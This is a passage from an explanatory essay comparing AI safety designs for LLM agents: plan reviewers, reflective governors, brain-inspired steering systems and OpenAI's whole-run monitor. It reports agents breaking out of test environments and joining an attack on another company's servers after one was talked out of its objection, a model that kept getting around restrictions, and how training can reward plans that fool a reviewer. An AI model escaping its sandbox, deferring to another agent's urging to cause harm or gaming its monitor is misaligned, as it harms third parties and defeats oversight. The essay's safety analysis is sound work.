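Herd reports no test of the design. He argues that structured prompting can work around an LLM's blind spots, citing tree of thoughts, which raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. The same method did badly on the Tower of Hanoi in the comparison with MAP, so the benefit varies widely between tasks. MAP is the tested system most like Herd's reviewer, but its Monitor checked moves against two exact rules. Judging whether a plan respects a person's wishes is harder, and the reviewer may interpret those wishes differently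 from the person who wrote them down. Herd does not consider internal review reliable enough for an agent that works unsupervised, and wants to combine it with outside review and safety training.

### A governor that blocks actions

In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) separate reflection from decision-making. One part of the agent proposes an action, and a reflective layer uses models of the agent, other people and current norms to predict the action's consequences. The layer can then allow the action, or block it and request an alternative. They start from Socrates's description of an inner sign that sometimes held him back from an action but never proposed one.

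This separation makes the rules easier to change. If the user decides to let the agent delete temporary files, a designer can update the reflective layer's model of what is allowed without retraining the part that makes decisions.

Lewis and Sarkadi describe four tiers of reflective agent, each of which adds to the one before. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tier | What it adds | In the disk example |
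|---|---|---|
| 1 | What-if questions about proposed actions, and the power to block them | The layer stops the deletion |
| 2 | Learning new models from experience | It learns that this user keeps photographs in unlabelled folders |
| 3 | Several possible ways forward, including safe ways to withdraw | It suggests asking the user, using another disk or stopping |
| 4 | Expressing what it has learned in new forms | It derives a general rule about actions that nobody can undo |

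An agent at the third tier could also check whether it is stuck, which would help the agent that keeps repeating a failed installation command.

The design is a sketch that combines a textbook learning agent with an existing model of self-aware software. Parts of it have forerunners, such as the "consequence engine" that Blum, Winfield and Hafner developed for robots, which simulates the robot in its surroundings to predict what an action would lead to. Lewis and Sarkadi also cite a controlled experiment from 2013 as evidence that systems with self-monitoring in an external layer are easier to build, but not that they behave better.

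Two of the open problems that Lewis and Sarkadi list are serious for safety. The agent would have to learn accurate models of a complex world while working in it, because an agent whose simulation leaves out the value of the photographs will approve deleting them. Designers would also need a way to represent values that people interpret differently. Lewis and Sarkadi write that reflective AI will be "no silver bullet" and does not relieve people of responsibility for what they delegate.

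### A small system that supplies the goals

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is more concerned with what makes a plan attractive to an agent than with reviewing the plan afterwards. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he considers how people could safely use artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. He divides the brain into a large learning system, which includes the cortex, and a small steering system, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

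The learning system acquires knowledge and skills during life. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the cortex at the start of life to an untrained neural network, and describes the steering system as a relatively fixed set of evolved rules. The steering system sends the learning system signals such as rewards. In a deliberately simplified example, Byrnes suggests that similar learning algorithms could produce a squirrel's behaviour if the brainstem rewarded burying nuts, and a person's if it rewarded social status.

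The PFC and the DMN's main regions are parts of the cortex, so on this account they belong to the learning system. An engineer who copies the steering system therefore copies a different part of the brain than one who builds an "artificial PFC". The steering system also differs from a monitor in that it determines what counts as good or bad for the agent, whereas a monitor needs such a standard before it can judge anything.

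Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, makes a related argument in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). LLMs learn mostly from text, and only a final round of training rewards helpful and harmless behaviour. In brains, a small set of wants, such as hunger, keeps control over a much larger cognitive system, and Zador recommends this arrangement as a lesson for AI safety.

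Zador's main example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of their separate environments during a cybersecurity test. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but dropped the objection when another urged it to continue. For Zador, a system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes what it does. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these agents had monitoring without control. The incident supports Zador's description of the problem, but it is not evidence that a built-in set of wants would have solved it.

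*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* sketches how the division could work in an LLM agent:

1. The LLM generates several candidate "thoughts", each about a sentence long.
2. Extra output layers on the same network score each thought for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. A function written by people combines the scores into a single value.
4. The thought with the highest value enters the agent's context if that value is positive. If the value is very high and the thought proposes an action, the program carries it out.

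The function in the third step strongly affects what the agent does. Suppose the thought "delete the photographs" scores 0.9 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness, while "ask the user" scores 0.2 for both. Adding the scores gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the agent deletes the photographs. Taking the lower of each pair gives −0.4 and 0.2, so it asks the user. People can read this function and correct it, which they cannot easily do with preferences spread through a network's weights. But the scores still come from trained layers, and if those layers rate the deletion as harmless, no function can correct the decision.

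The sketch differs from the brain in several ways. During use, its steering function receives no information from the senses and never corrects the scoring layers. The layers would learn from labels written by other AI systems. This training would start early, alongside the model's training on text, on the view that later fine-tuning cannot hold a model to one robust pattern of behaviour. The planned next step was to build a generator for the training data, and there are no results yet.

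Byrnes does not offer a finished module either. In his preprint, he calls the safe use of brain-like AGI "an open technical problem". In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) also expects the danger to come from a learning algorithm different from LLMs and more powerful than them, so his account may be of limited use for today's language-model agents.

### Whether the brain is a safe model to copy

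The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes a broader case for borrowing from neuroscience. It describes people as the only known agents with general intelligence, and argues that they cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely and can cooperate. It attributes these properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. The research directions it evaluates include copying that architecture, scaling up designs inspired by human cognition, training AI on brain recordings and using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems. A separate monitor is at most a small part of these directions.

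The argument assumes that an AI built like a person would be as safe as a person, and that this would be safe enough. Charlie Steiner questioned both assumptions in the discussion of Cameron Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). People are not always safe for one another, and their limited abilities may partly shape their morals. A design that is trustworthy at human level might not remain trustworthy with ten times the resources.

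Byrnes replied with a weaker claim, that some people have the kinds of motives we would want in an AGI, so the approach is promising but needs more work. He also pointed out that unusually inventive people do not seem to have worse motives than others. This is some evidence against Steiner's worry within the human range, but it doesn't show what happens far outside that range. Motives also depend on life experience, which engineers could not reproduce exactly even if they copied the right algorithms.

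### Shared aims, training pressure and changing goals

A reviewer built from the same model as the agent may share the agent's errors, as the tests of shared blind spots suggest, and also its aims. To address this, Herd proposes using new instances and, where possible, different types of LLM. A new instance helps if the agent has started playing a hostile character during a long exchange, but not if training has given every copy of the model the same unwanted tendency.

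The Hugging Face incident shows that running many instances is not a safeguard in itself. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a person. However, those agents were exchanging messages, and reviewing was not their job. A reviewer with its own instructions and no contact with the agent might have behaved differently.

Training the agent to pass the review creates another risk. Suppose the agent earns 1 point when it completes a task with an approved plan, and nothing otherwise. Safe plans complete the task 50% of the time and the reviewer approves 90% of them, so they earn 0.45 points on average. Harmful plans complete the task 95% of the time. If the reviewer mistakenly approves 60% of them, they earn 0.57 points on average, so training favours them. In this example, the reviewer would have to catch more than about 53% of harmful plans, rather than 40%, for safe plans to earn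 more. Even then, training would reward any type of harmful plan that the reviewer tends to miss.

In Herd's design, the review only decides whether a plan goes ahead, so an agent without further reinforcement learning has no direct pressure to deceive the reviewer. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* does involve training, and relies on several narrow scores being harder to exploit than one broad score. Lewis and Sarkadi's third tier is more exposed to the problem because the agent learns from having its actions blocked, and it may learn only to avoid being blocked rather than to avoid the harm.

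Repeated attempts make a reviewer less effective, even without training. If the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, its chance of approving at least one of ten such plans is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Referring the matter to a person after two rejections would keep that chance below 10%.

An agent that reflects on itself might also come to reject its goals. In the discussion of Berg's essay, Byrnes considers an AGI that has acceptable motives in its ordinary work but, when it reflects on them, would rather not have them. He thinks this failure is likely and serious enough to study separately. Lewis and Sarkadi's agent could assess whether a different reward function would better serve its higher-level goals, which is useful if those goals are right but risky if the agent has misunderstood them.

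A fixed steering system seems to offer some protection because the learning system cannot rewrite it, but people can learn to override their inborn drives. Berg gives the example of Jim, who has an inborn dislike of bitter food but learns to prefer a healthy diet. This preference is good for Jim, but the same ability could let an agent override a drive that its designers included for safety. Herd deliberately leaves the long-term stability of goals out of his proposal.

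### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

None of these proposals includes a test on a working LLM agent. The closest example is a monitor that OpenAI built for practical reasons, without a brain model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept trying, and it took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured.

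Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A reviewer that sees only the next action can miss such an outcome, and so can one that approves a plan at the start if the agent later departs from it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. This monitor has firmer control than Khan and Khan's Companion, which gave advice, and it leaves the final decision to a person.

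OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI does not report the monitor's detection or false-alarm rates, though it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, so some actions may have failed to recur by chance. OpenAI also changed the model itself, for example by training it to remember instructions better over long runs, so the calm weeks after access resumed cannot be attributed to the monitor alone.
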